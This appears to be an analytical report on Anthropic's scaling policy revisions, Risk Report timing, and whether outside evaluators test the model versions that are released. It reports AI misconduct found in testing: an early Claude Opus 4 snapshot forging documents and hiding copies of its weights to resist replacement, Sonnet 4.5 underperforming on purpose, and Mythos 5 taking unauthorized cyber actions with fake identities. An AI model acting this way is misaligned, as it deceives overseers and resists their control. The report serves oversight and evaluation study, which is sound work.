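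Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Risk Reports, with separate discussions of significantly more capable models |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
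| 3.2 | April 29 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | New threshold for novel weapons; revised rules for updates on individual models |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Reports can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; revised threshold for automated AI research |

Some of these revisions changed which gains in capability would reach a threshold. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the model has had to be able to replace scarce experts, but the weapons need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. A model that becomes much more useful to experts without replacing them could therefore reach the old threshold but not the new one. The policy still has no separate threshold for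 cyberattacks.

The threshold for automated AI research now depends partly on evidence that no test of a snapshot can provide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach it. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic would judge the second from the trend across several model generations, so it matters less which snapshot of one model it tested.

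### What a Risk Report covers, and when

Under version 3.4, each Risk Report covers every model publicly deployed on its coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers an internal model if, by publication, Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

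Under version 3.0, a report had to cover the models that were public when the report was published. Anthropic said the coverage date would make it easier to write thorough reports without adding very recent developments at short notice. This aim is reasonable, but the coverage date lengthens the time a new model can be missing from the latest report.

The August 2026 report, for example, came out on August 14 with a coverage date of July 15. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between those dates, so the report did not have to cover it. If Anthropic takes the full six months to publish the next report, a model released on July 16 could wait almost seven months for its first Risk Report. Anthropic did assess Opus 5 in the model's system card. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "like quite a while".

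A Risk Report can also correct an earlier one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that the company's August report downgraded its February verdict. The problem was a missing safeguard, not a gain in capability, but a later report could also reveal a late gain months after it began to matter.

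### What version 3.3 changed about updates on individual models

Version 3.4 calls the analyses published between Risk Reports "off-cycle updates" and requires them in two situations. Anthropic must publish one when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any of those already analyzed models.

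Anthropic described the May revision only as refining its approach to these updates. The present wording probably dates from that revision, because the changelog for version 3.4 lists no change to it. The most important difference from version 3.0 is the baseline. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in the most recent Risk Report, but it now compares the model with any whose risks it has analyzed in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document.

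Version 3.4 makes it easier for a series of moderate gains to pass without an update. Suppose a Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases B, C and D, each somewhat better than the last and each with a risk analysis in its system card. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to compare D with A, and the combined gain might be significant, whereas under version 3.4 it compares D with C. Version 2.2 was closer to version 3.0 in this respect, since small updates could not reset its baseline.

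The change has limited practical effect as long as Anthropic publishes a system card with every release, because B and C join the baseline only once Anthropic has analyzed their risks. The next Risk Report must also cover any of these models still in public use on its coverage date. But the analysis in a system card may be thin, and it could apparently still serve as part of the baseline for the next release. The chemical and biological assessment of Opus 4.8, for example, relied on a comparison with a stronger model.

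### Which weights must Anthropic test, and who decides?

Version 3.4 doesn't specify which weights Anthropic must test. A Risk Report must include capability and alignment evaluations for each covered model, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to run them on the deployed version or to repeat them after further training. The fourfold and six-month triggers now appear only in the changelog, which records that version 2.0 introduced them. The section on Risk Reports also has no equivalent of the forecasts that version 2.2 required.

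Anthropic judges whether a model is "significantly more capable", and the policy gives no figure or test for this. Version 2.2 had numerical criteria for "notably more capable". The new phrase also doesn't specify which abilities count. If late training made a model much better at planning laboratory work but little better at anything else, Anthropic could reasonably decide either way.

The Responsible Scaling Officer still interprets the policy and, with the CEO, approves each Risk Report. About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. The reviewers could check whether Anthropic published a required analysis on time, but they are not meant to judge substantive outcomes, so they might not question a decision that no analysis was needed.

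External review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time, and concluded that it depends on trust. He still counted the Risk Reports among the policy's most important parts.

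Anthropic has sought outside opinions on its Risk Reports, and reviewers have not always agreed with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the 5.2 models followed four days later. Such a review can show that Anthropic misjudged a gain, but this one came too late to affect the next release.

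### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of the new rules. Anthropic began using the model internally on February 24, 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect. On April 7, it announced the model and published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which contained the discussion that the policy required for a significantly more capable model. By then, some outside companies already had access to the model.

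The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* makes two complaints, one about these companies' early access and one about internal use.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Version 3.0 takes effect; Anthropic begins using Mythos Preview internally |
| Several weeks before April 7 | Some launch partners begin using the model |
| About March 26 | Earliest possible 30-day deadline for a discussion of internal use |
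| April 2 | Version 3.1 takes effect |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and publishes the discussion |

The complaint about early access depends on the meaning of "publicly deploy", which version 3.0 did not define. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to large technology and security companies and more than 40 other organizations, and said many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. In the system card, Anthropic cited the rule about significantly more capable models and stated that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. The post's author inferred that Anthropic regarded the April 7 release as a public deployment, even though the model wasn't generally available. The author saw no principled reason, if so, to treat the partners' earlier access differently, and concluded that Anthropic had probably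 broken its policy.

One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means access for the general public, which did not have access to Mythos Preview. On this reading, the rule did not apply to the model, and the passage in the system card may have been left over from an earlier card or from plans for a wider release. Others answered that Anthropic itself had cited the rule. They also found it odd that a policy covering internal use and general release would have no category for a limited release to outside companies.

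Anthropic's wording gives the author's argument some further support. In the system card, Anthropic paraphrased the rule as applying "if we release a model", and in the risk update it wrote that it had first "released" Mythos Preview to a small group of outside customers. By that paraphrase, the earlier access should have counted. But this is only a matter of word choice, and the policy's actual term is "publicly deploy". Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint.

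The complaint about internal use is weaker. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had 30 days to publish a discussion after determining that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic published the discussion 42 days after internal use began, but the 30 days started with the determination, which had no deadline of its own. The discussion was on time if Anthropic made the determination on about March 8 or later, and no deadline applied if it never made one.

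It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview met that standard. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which replied that Anthropic should have treated Mythos Preview as covered. The author was less sure, because "significant" could refer to the size of the risk or to the increase over earlier models.

Version 3.4 resolves only that last ambiguity. An internal model now counts if its risks "significantly exceed" those of models Anthropic has already analyzed, which makes clear that the criterion is the increase in risk. But Anthropic still hasn't defined "publicly deploy", and the 30 days still begin when Anthropic makes its determination. A similar dispute could arise over the next limited release.

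### Why early access changes which version matters

When a model becomes dangerous depends on the kind of risk. The public can't misuse a model before getting access to it, so tests of the released version are the most relevant to that risk. But a misaligned model could sabotage research or influence the training of its successor as soon as Anthropic's staff start using it. For partners, the version that matters is the one they receive, which may be older than the released version.

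An early snapshot can be the right version to test. If employees use a February snapshot for six weeks, tests of the April version come too late to justify that use and may not describe the model they had. Anthropic would need to test the February version before staff began using it, and test again if later training changed the model substantially. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section on its review process before internal deployment, but version 3.4 of the policy does not require Anthropic to decide, before deploying a model internally, whether that model needs its own analysis.

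Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, Mowshowitz gave figures of 62.8% for Model 2, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A rule that applied only at public release would miss a model like Model 2, so the policy's provisions on internal models are an important addition.

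### One late gain under both policies

The two policies treat the hypothetical model from the previous section differently. Its uplift was 2.4 times in the April 1 trial. By its release on May 20, the uplift had risen to 2.9 times, just over the limit, and Anthropic had not repeated the trial.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic might not have to run new tests until October 1. Under version 3.4, its obligation depends on whether the released model is significantly more capable than all earlier models, not on how it compares with its own April snapshot. If it is, Anthropic must publish an analysis at release. Anthropic could cite the April trial in that analysis and argue that the result still holds. If it isn't, Anthropic can wait for the next Risk Report.

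If the previous report came out on February 15, the next would be due by August 15, less than three months after the release. That report would have to cover the model if it was still publicly deployed on the coverage date.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| New tests required before May 20 | No | No |
| Published risk analysis required by May 20 | No | Only if the model is significantly more capable than all those already analyzed |
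| Next regular assessment | Comprehensive assessment due October 1 | Risk Report by August 15 |
| Evidence required for that assessment | New tests strong enough to support a rule-out | Evaluations of the model, possibly including the April trial |

In this example, version 3.4 would lead to a public account of the model's risks sooner, while version 2.2 would eventually require new tests. Neither would necessarily reveal before release that the model had passed the limit.

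Early access could make the late gain even easier to miss under version 3.4. Suppose partners receive the April snapshot on April 22 and Anthropic publishes its analysis that day, the timing the forum post's author would have wanted for Mythos Preview. The public would learn promptly about the version partners were using. But version 3.4 does not distinguish a model from its snapshots, so Anthropic could regard the model as already analyzed. It would then owe another analysis on May 20 only if it judged the final version significantly more capable than the April one. An increase in uplift from 2.4 to 2.9 times might not qualify.

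## What can outside evaluators conclude from testing an early snapshot?

Outside evaluators can find out what an early snapshot can do and how it behaves in their tests, but the released model may differ in both. The nonprofit Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 readily deceived people, but the released version did so less often. The UK government's testers found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete one of their simulated cyberattacks, but a newer version completed it.

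### Which versions outsiders received

Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) before its release. In the introduction to their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) identified the model by its release date, October 22, 2024, but the date alone doesn't show whether they had the exact weights that customers got. Anthropic reported that the same two institutes tested "the new Claude Opus 4 model" before deployment for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but it didn't specify which snapshot they tested.

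| Model | Outside evaluator | Version | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | US AISI and UK AISI | Upgraded model, identified by release date | Before release in October 2024 |
| Opus 4 | US AISI and UK AISI | Snapshot not specified | Before release in May 2025 |
| Opus 4 | Apollo Research | Early snapshot, then the released model | Before and after release |
| Opus 4.1 | No new government testing | Anthropic relied on the assessments of Opus 4 | – |
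| Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Late snapshots | UK AISI had access from seven days before release |
| Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot | Before release in November 2025 |
| Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | A checkpoint | No formal assessment |
| Opus 4.6 | METR | Released model, plus Anthropic's unredacted risk report | After release in February 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | UK AISI | One checkpoint, then a newer one | The first before deployment |
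| Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Model with its cyber safeguards disabled | Results published weeks before Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Similar US organizations, but not UK AISI | – | Before release in September 2026 |
| Mythos 5.2 | METR | Early version | Before release in November 2026 |

Anthropic wrote that it had shared "late pre-deployment snapshots" of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the evaluators' summaries, which it printed on the next two pages, have "an early snapshot" in square brackets in place of the model's name. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a snapshot from a week before release would be late in training but earlier than the final one. A reader who saw only the summaries could think the snapshot was much older than it was.

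UK AISI received its Sonnet 4.5 snapshot on September 22, 2025, a week before the model's release. Both evaluators called their findings preliminary. Anthropic then compared the snapshots with the deployed model, found no significant differences "on the dimensions that we or they studied", and expected the findings to be reasonably representative. This disclosure is useful, and more than outsiders got for Opus 4. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covered behavior such as deception and self-preservation, not weapons-related ability.

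Outside evaluators don't always reach a verdict, even when they have access to a snapshot or more time to test it. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's page of past assessments, Apollo received a checkpoint of Opus 4.6 but declined to provide any formal assessment.

### Apollo's advice against releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment of Opus 4. Apollo tested an early snapshot for in-context scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal it picked up from its instructions, against the wishes of the people in charge. In one scenario, the model works for a fictional company and learns that a version with different goals will replace it. Apollo measures how often the model resorts to deception or sabotage.

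The results depend heavily on the prompt. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes three settings. With a "strong goal nudge", Apollo tells the model to achieve its goal and adds that nothing else matters. With "no nudge", Apollo only gives the model the goal. One test, which checks whether the model underperforms on purpose, also has a version with no goal.

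Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and that it sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterward. In the most extreme transcript, the model forged a "legally binding" commitment to an animal-welfare strategy, with fake signatures from regulators and shareholders. It also hid backup copies of what it took to be its own weights and wrote scripts to restore its preferred policy after its removal. The plan would probably have failed even in the test environment, partly because the model had set up its scheduled task incorrectly.

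Apollo judged that the snapshot couldn't cause catastrophic harm when it schemed, and that it was worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at sabotaging other AI models. Apollo still advised against deploying it "either internally or externally" because the snapshot schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful to it.

### Anthropic's explanation and the retest

Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests and called the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly concerning. It attributed Apollo's findings largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful instructions in system prompts, the text a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. While investigating, it found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and fixing the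 problem took several kinds of changes to its training.

The changes made a large difference in Anthropic's own tests. Early snapshots had almost always complied when a system prompt asked them to deceive users, for example by selling sham medical products, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model when it published the system card, but based on similar scenarios, it believed the model would behave roughly in line with other deployed models.

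Apollo retested the released model, with Anthropic's permission, and published the comparison in June 2025. Its software filled the scenarios with believable dates. In the published transcripts, these dates fall in late April for the snapshot and late May for the released model. If they are close to the real test dates, Apollo tested the snapshot three to four weeks before the release.

Scheming fell by about half in the settings with no nudge or no goal. Five test results improved and one got worse, and the overall reduction was statistically significant. With the strong nudge, four improved and three got worse, and the overall change was not significant. The released Opus 4 still schemed more often than every Sonnet model in the comparison.

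The retest supports only part of Anthropic's account. Training had clearly improved the model, but Anthropic's description of it as "roughly in line with other deployed models" was somewhat optimistic, at least on these tests. If obedience was the main cause, one would expect the fix to help most with the most forceful prompts, but it made no clear difference there. One possible reason is that Apollo's prompts weren't openly harmful. They told the model to pursue a goal such as renewable energy at any cost, so training against harmful instructions may not have applied.

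Apollo Research was still unsure whether its recommendation had been adequate or too cautious. It explained that it had meant a soft recommendation to investigate and do more safety training before deploying this checkpoint. Apollo hadn't known how Anthropic had trained the model, which safety level would apply or what protections Anthropic planned. Without that information, an evaluator can describe a snapshot's behavior but is poorly placed to advise on a release.

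Advice against internal deployment still matters even if later training could fix the problem, because staff may already be using the snapshot that failed. Anthropic deployed several early snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 internally.

### An ability that appeared after the test

Before Mythos Preview was deployed, UK AISI tested it on two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack. The model could not complete Cooling Tower, the range that focuses on systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so UK AISI warned that the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and UK AISI expected better results with more tokens.

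Anthropic later gave UK AISI a newer checkpoint. UK AISI reported that the new checkpoint got stronger results than the previous version and that both ranges had been beaten for the first time. Some of the gain could have come from larger budgets or better tools if these had also changed, but UK AISI attributed it to the new checkpoint.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also distinguished an "early" internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" version, which Anthropic released to its partners. The April version is probably the checkpoint that UK AISI received later, though the two accounts don't establish this. On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was not notably better than GPT-5.5,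 and Epoch AI suggested that the disagreement arose partly because there were two versions.

If someone had ruled out a danger because Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the conclusion would have held for the first checkpoint but not the second. No formal verdict depended on the result, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. But the same thing could happen with a biological test, and a formal verdict would depend on that result.

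The Apollo and UK AISI results therefore call for different responses. If testers find bad behavior, the developer can retrain the model and test it again. Without a retest, the usual mistake is to think the released model is worse than it is. When testers find that an ability is missing, nobody has an obvious reason to retest, so people may think the released model is safer than it is. Mythos 5.2 was an exception because its early version was stronger than the released model. If METR had ruled out an AI research danger for the early version, that conclusion would probably have held for the released model too.

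Apollo Research's scheming tests don't cleanly separate behavior from ability. If a model schemes even once, it must be capable of basic scheming. But Apollo could not conclude that a model scoring 0.7 was more capable of scheming than one scoring 0.3, because the lower-scoring model might be less inclined to scheme. So the halved rate for Opus 4 isn't evidence that the released model had lost any ability.

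A snapshot can also have an ability that testing doesn't reveal. Apollo found that the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot sometimes underperformed on purpose when it had clues that a high score would lead Anthropic to train the ability away. The snapshot also referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1, and Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained its low rate of deception. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance in a small review of its own dangerous-capability tests, which may be because those tests look less like traps.

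### Who has access now

In September 2026, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar US organizations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. ITPro described this as the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. If Opus 4.1 counts, it was not the first, since Anthropic arranged no new government testing for that update either.

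Later the same month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes this to Politico's sources. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on September 22. A senior US official told Politico this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it had not stopped UK AISI from testing earlier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

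Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that UK AISI had recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, before it was excluded from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. In one run, an agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project, using made-up identities to win over a maintainer, but a person rejected the code. UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards, so the setup didn't reflect commercial use. Anthropic later reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, but UK AISI could not check this improvement before the release.

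METR's access, by contrast, grew. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like that of its own staff. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require METR to remove only material in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the content.

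UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those at the bottom and can publish without approval. Organizations in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio specializes in biosecurity, where Anthropic has relied most on older snapshots, so the specialists best placed to judge a late capability gain there may have the least freedom to report it.

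Before October, METR relied more on documents and on models already in public use. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also includes METR's own evidence, such as early results on a programming test and impressions from the model's public deployment. METR has also estimated "time horizons" for Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert.

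Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who welcomed the step but argued that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests. His worry is reasonable for an audit of the whole company, but checking which version Anthropic tested is a much smaller job.

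### How outsiders could confirm that versions match

The simplest evidence is a version identifier. A cryptographic hash would work, which is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, whereas two versions of a model can share a name, as the two versions of Mythos Preview did. Anthropic could record the hash of every snapshot it tests or shares, and METR's staff could compare it with the hash of the weights that Anthropic serves to customers. They wouldn't need to know the model's architecture, so the redaction rules should not prevent this.

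A matching hash proves that the weights are identical, but a different hash doesn't show how much they have changed. A company might compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run, which would change the hash but perhaps barely affect the model's ability. A helpful-only variant's hash could never match the released model's. When the hashes differ, METR would need to know which snapshot the variant came from, what training followed, and on which tasks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators' access to extend to training and safeguards, so METR may be able to see records of this training. An outside evaluator who receives only a link to a model can't see those records and has to rely on what Anthropic says.

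When the snapshot and the released model have different weights, repeating a few tests on the released model can show whether the difference matters, as long as the tests include enough tasks. Suppose the snapshot solves 50% of 100 tasks and the released model can solve 60%. With one attempt at each task, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a real gain of 10 points could easily look like chance. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 300 tasks to detect that gain 80% of the time, or somewhat fewer if both models are given the same tasks.

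An evaluator confirming a rule-out could focus on tasks that the snapshot failed, since a new ability would show up there. UK AISI's ranges worked this way, because completing Cooling Tower was a clear change that needed little statistical analysis. But an unchanged model may fail a task by bad luck and pass it on the next attempt. To tell luck from a real gain, the evaluator has to give both the snapshot and the later version several attempts.

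Testing after release removes most of the doubt about which version the evaluator has, and Apollo's retest of Opus 4 shows that a small organization can do it within weeks. But products like Fable 5 have safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, so an evaluator with ordinary access would partly be testing that model. To measure what the stronger model can do, the evaluator needs a version without those safeguards, like the one UK AISI used for its cyber tests of Mythos 5.

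A test after release also comes too late to prevent the first weeks of exposure. Anthropic can still strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't undo misuse that has already happened. The best arrangement would probably be for outside evaluators to run their slow tests on a snapshot, repeat the most informative ones on the final weights before release, and have METR confirm from the hashes that Anthropic shipped those same weights.

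## What do critics and reporting standards ask for, and what can be said in reply?

Most critics address the whole AI industry, and few write about snapshots. The most specific request about snapshots comes from a reporting standard, which asks companies to name the version tested for each result and estimate how far it differs from the released one. Anthropic could do this with little effort. Running every test on the released weights would be much harder, because human trials would delay each release and probably be too small to detect a modest change.

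### Should every test use the released weights?

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. They argued that tests on the final model let outsiders understand the risks of the system people use, while earlier snapshots may have "substantially different (often lesser) capabilities".

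They wrote that a company would ideally test models both with and without safeguards, rather than testing only the released version. They also noted that removing safeguards can lower a score, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's o1.

Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies, records that the final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran on the version Anthropic released. It gives the same entry for OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. This counts in Anthropic's favor and broadly fits the system card. But Sonnet 4.5 had no human trials, and a single entry for a whole model could easily leave out an exception like the Opus 4.5 trials, which used an older snapshot. Such entries can also depend on a company's own word. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) relies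 on xAI's answer to a survey for its statement that xAI released the version it had last tested.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a good argument against moving all testing to the end, because developing a powerful model and using it internally can already endanger the public. METR therefore recommended that companies put more emphasis on testing earlier and forecasting capabilities better, instead of doing more testing just before deployment. An early test can't show what later training added, though, so it doesn't replace a check on the final version.

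A strict rule could also discourage late safety improvements. Anthropic saw that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 obeyed harmful instructions, and corrected the problem. If any change to the weights invalidated the human trials, a correction like this would mean repeating them, and a company close to launch might prefer to leave the fault unfixed. The rule would need an exemption for changes that don't affect dangerous abilities. But to use it, the company would have to compare the two versions, which Anthropic already tries to do with its automated tests.

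### Naming the version behind each score

STREAM has a separate criterion for model versions. At a minimum, a company must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the deployed one, and whether each had its full safeguards. It must also label every evaluation with the version used. If an evaluation ran only on earlier or alternative versions, the company gets full credit only if it estimates how their capabilities differ from those of the deployed model.

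The estimate of the gap between versions can be rough. A company could run both versions on a test that neither has saturated, or describe how their training differed and the likely effect. McCaslin and colleagues accept even a brief qualitative description, because there is no established method. By that standard, Anthropic's remark that the Sonnet 4 trial snapshot was "likely less capable" would count as an estimate. Its statement that it expected two versions of Mythos 5 to be broadly similar probably would too, even though Anthropic had not compared them directly. A company can therefore report a version gap properly without showing that the gap is small.

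The first version of STREAM also covers only benchmarks. It offers preliminary guidance on human uplift trials but doesn't score those trials or expert red-teaming, where Anthropic has most often used older snapshots.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. The Claude 4 card reported LAB-Bench best, partly or fully meeting 11 of 23 applicable criteria. OpenAI's o3 report met at most 11 of 20, for a test of laboratory protocols, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

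One of their complaints about the Claude card concerned the 33 questions on biological weapons. Anthropic gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory or planning. This matters for snapshots because a few more weeks of reinforcement learning might improve a model's planning much more than its recall of facts.

None of the three companies stated concretely what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues credited Anthropic with publishing thresholds for individual tests but wanted to know how it would combine the results. Without that information, a reader who learns that the released model might score five points higher than the snapshot can't tell whether that would have mattered. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that a company may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole, and suggested that it publish an indicative,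 non-binding set of warning results.

A more recent comparison is more favorable to Anthropic. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface developers use to connect to a model. They asked whether an outsider could link a published safety evaluation to the model that customers reach. Only Anthropic named the version it had evaluated by a fixed identifier that developers can also request. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, for example, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't specify which of the dated snapshots in OpenAI's API produced the results.

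Even Anthropic only partly met this criterion. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so the identifier doesn't apply to every number. This is the closest any of these critics comes to complaining about Anthropic's snapshots, and Abraham and Bucknall raise it while explaining why Anthropic did better than the other eight companies.

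They also found that no company gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the evaluation. The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, so the obstacle isn't purely technical. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author audited the evidence.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers reporting across the whole field. Its transparency items include a question about model checkpoints, and its software has to work out when different names, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", refer to the same model. Across roughly 102,000 published results, the paper found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test.

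They also give a reason to be careful about asking for more paperwork. Forms that evaluators must fill in by hand duplicate work and have not caught on widely, so their own system collects most of its information from existing records. Anthropic's testing software could similarly save the snapshot's identifier with every score and print it in the system card. If the training history is commercially sensitive, STREAM lets a company give such details to an independent third party, which then vouches for them publicly. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably do this.

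### Testing the most capable version

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Steven Adler, who previously worked at OpenAI, argues that companies should train special versions of a model for a dangerous task, such as designing novel bioweapons, to find out how capable it can become. Otherwise, he argues, they underestimate the risk. According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to this approach, and it was unclear from public reports whether it was following through.

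Adler's criticism applies to Anthropic too, although it addresses the whole industry and isn't about old snapshots. A helpful-only variant refuses less, but that doesn't make it a specialist. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required general fine-tuning, which is less than training a model to be as good as possible at weapons work.

A commenter on the essay objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, because people keep building better software around it. Someone replied that this is generally true, but that companies sometimes already have specialized versions internally and don't seem to test those either.

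Adler's proposal could also make the choice of snapshot matter less. If specialist training improves a model's weapons planning more than the last few weeks of ordinary training do, testing a specialized early snapshot could be more cautious than testing the unmodified released model. Anthropic would still have to check that the later training hadn't made the model easier to specialize. Another drawback is that the company would have to create and guard a model that is unusually good at helping with weapons.

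*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research organization FAR.AI, asks companies to publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. It acknowledges that Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions to report what its models could do without safeguards. For the Claude cards, publishing both results would be most useful if the two versions came from the same point in training, so that only the safeguards differed.

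If a model deliberately underperforms on a test, no variant of it will reveal its best performance. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for this in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from the final snapshot, a helpful-only one and two partly trained ones. That mixture suits a check on the tests as a whole but leaves fewer transcripts from the final model. Anthropic considered it unlikely that a model would underperform on purpose without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that nobody should count on this remaining true, and that it might change just when the problem became serious.

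### Are the rules for retesting too loose?

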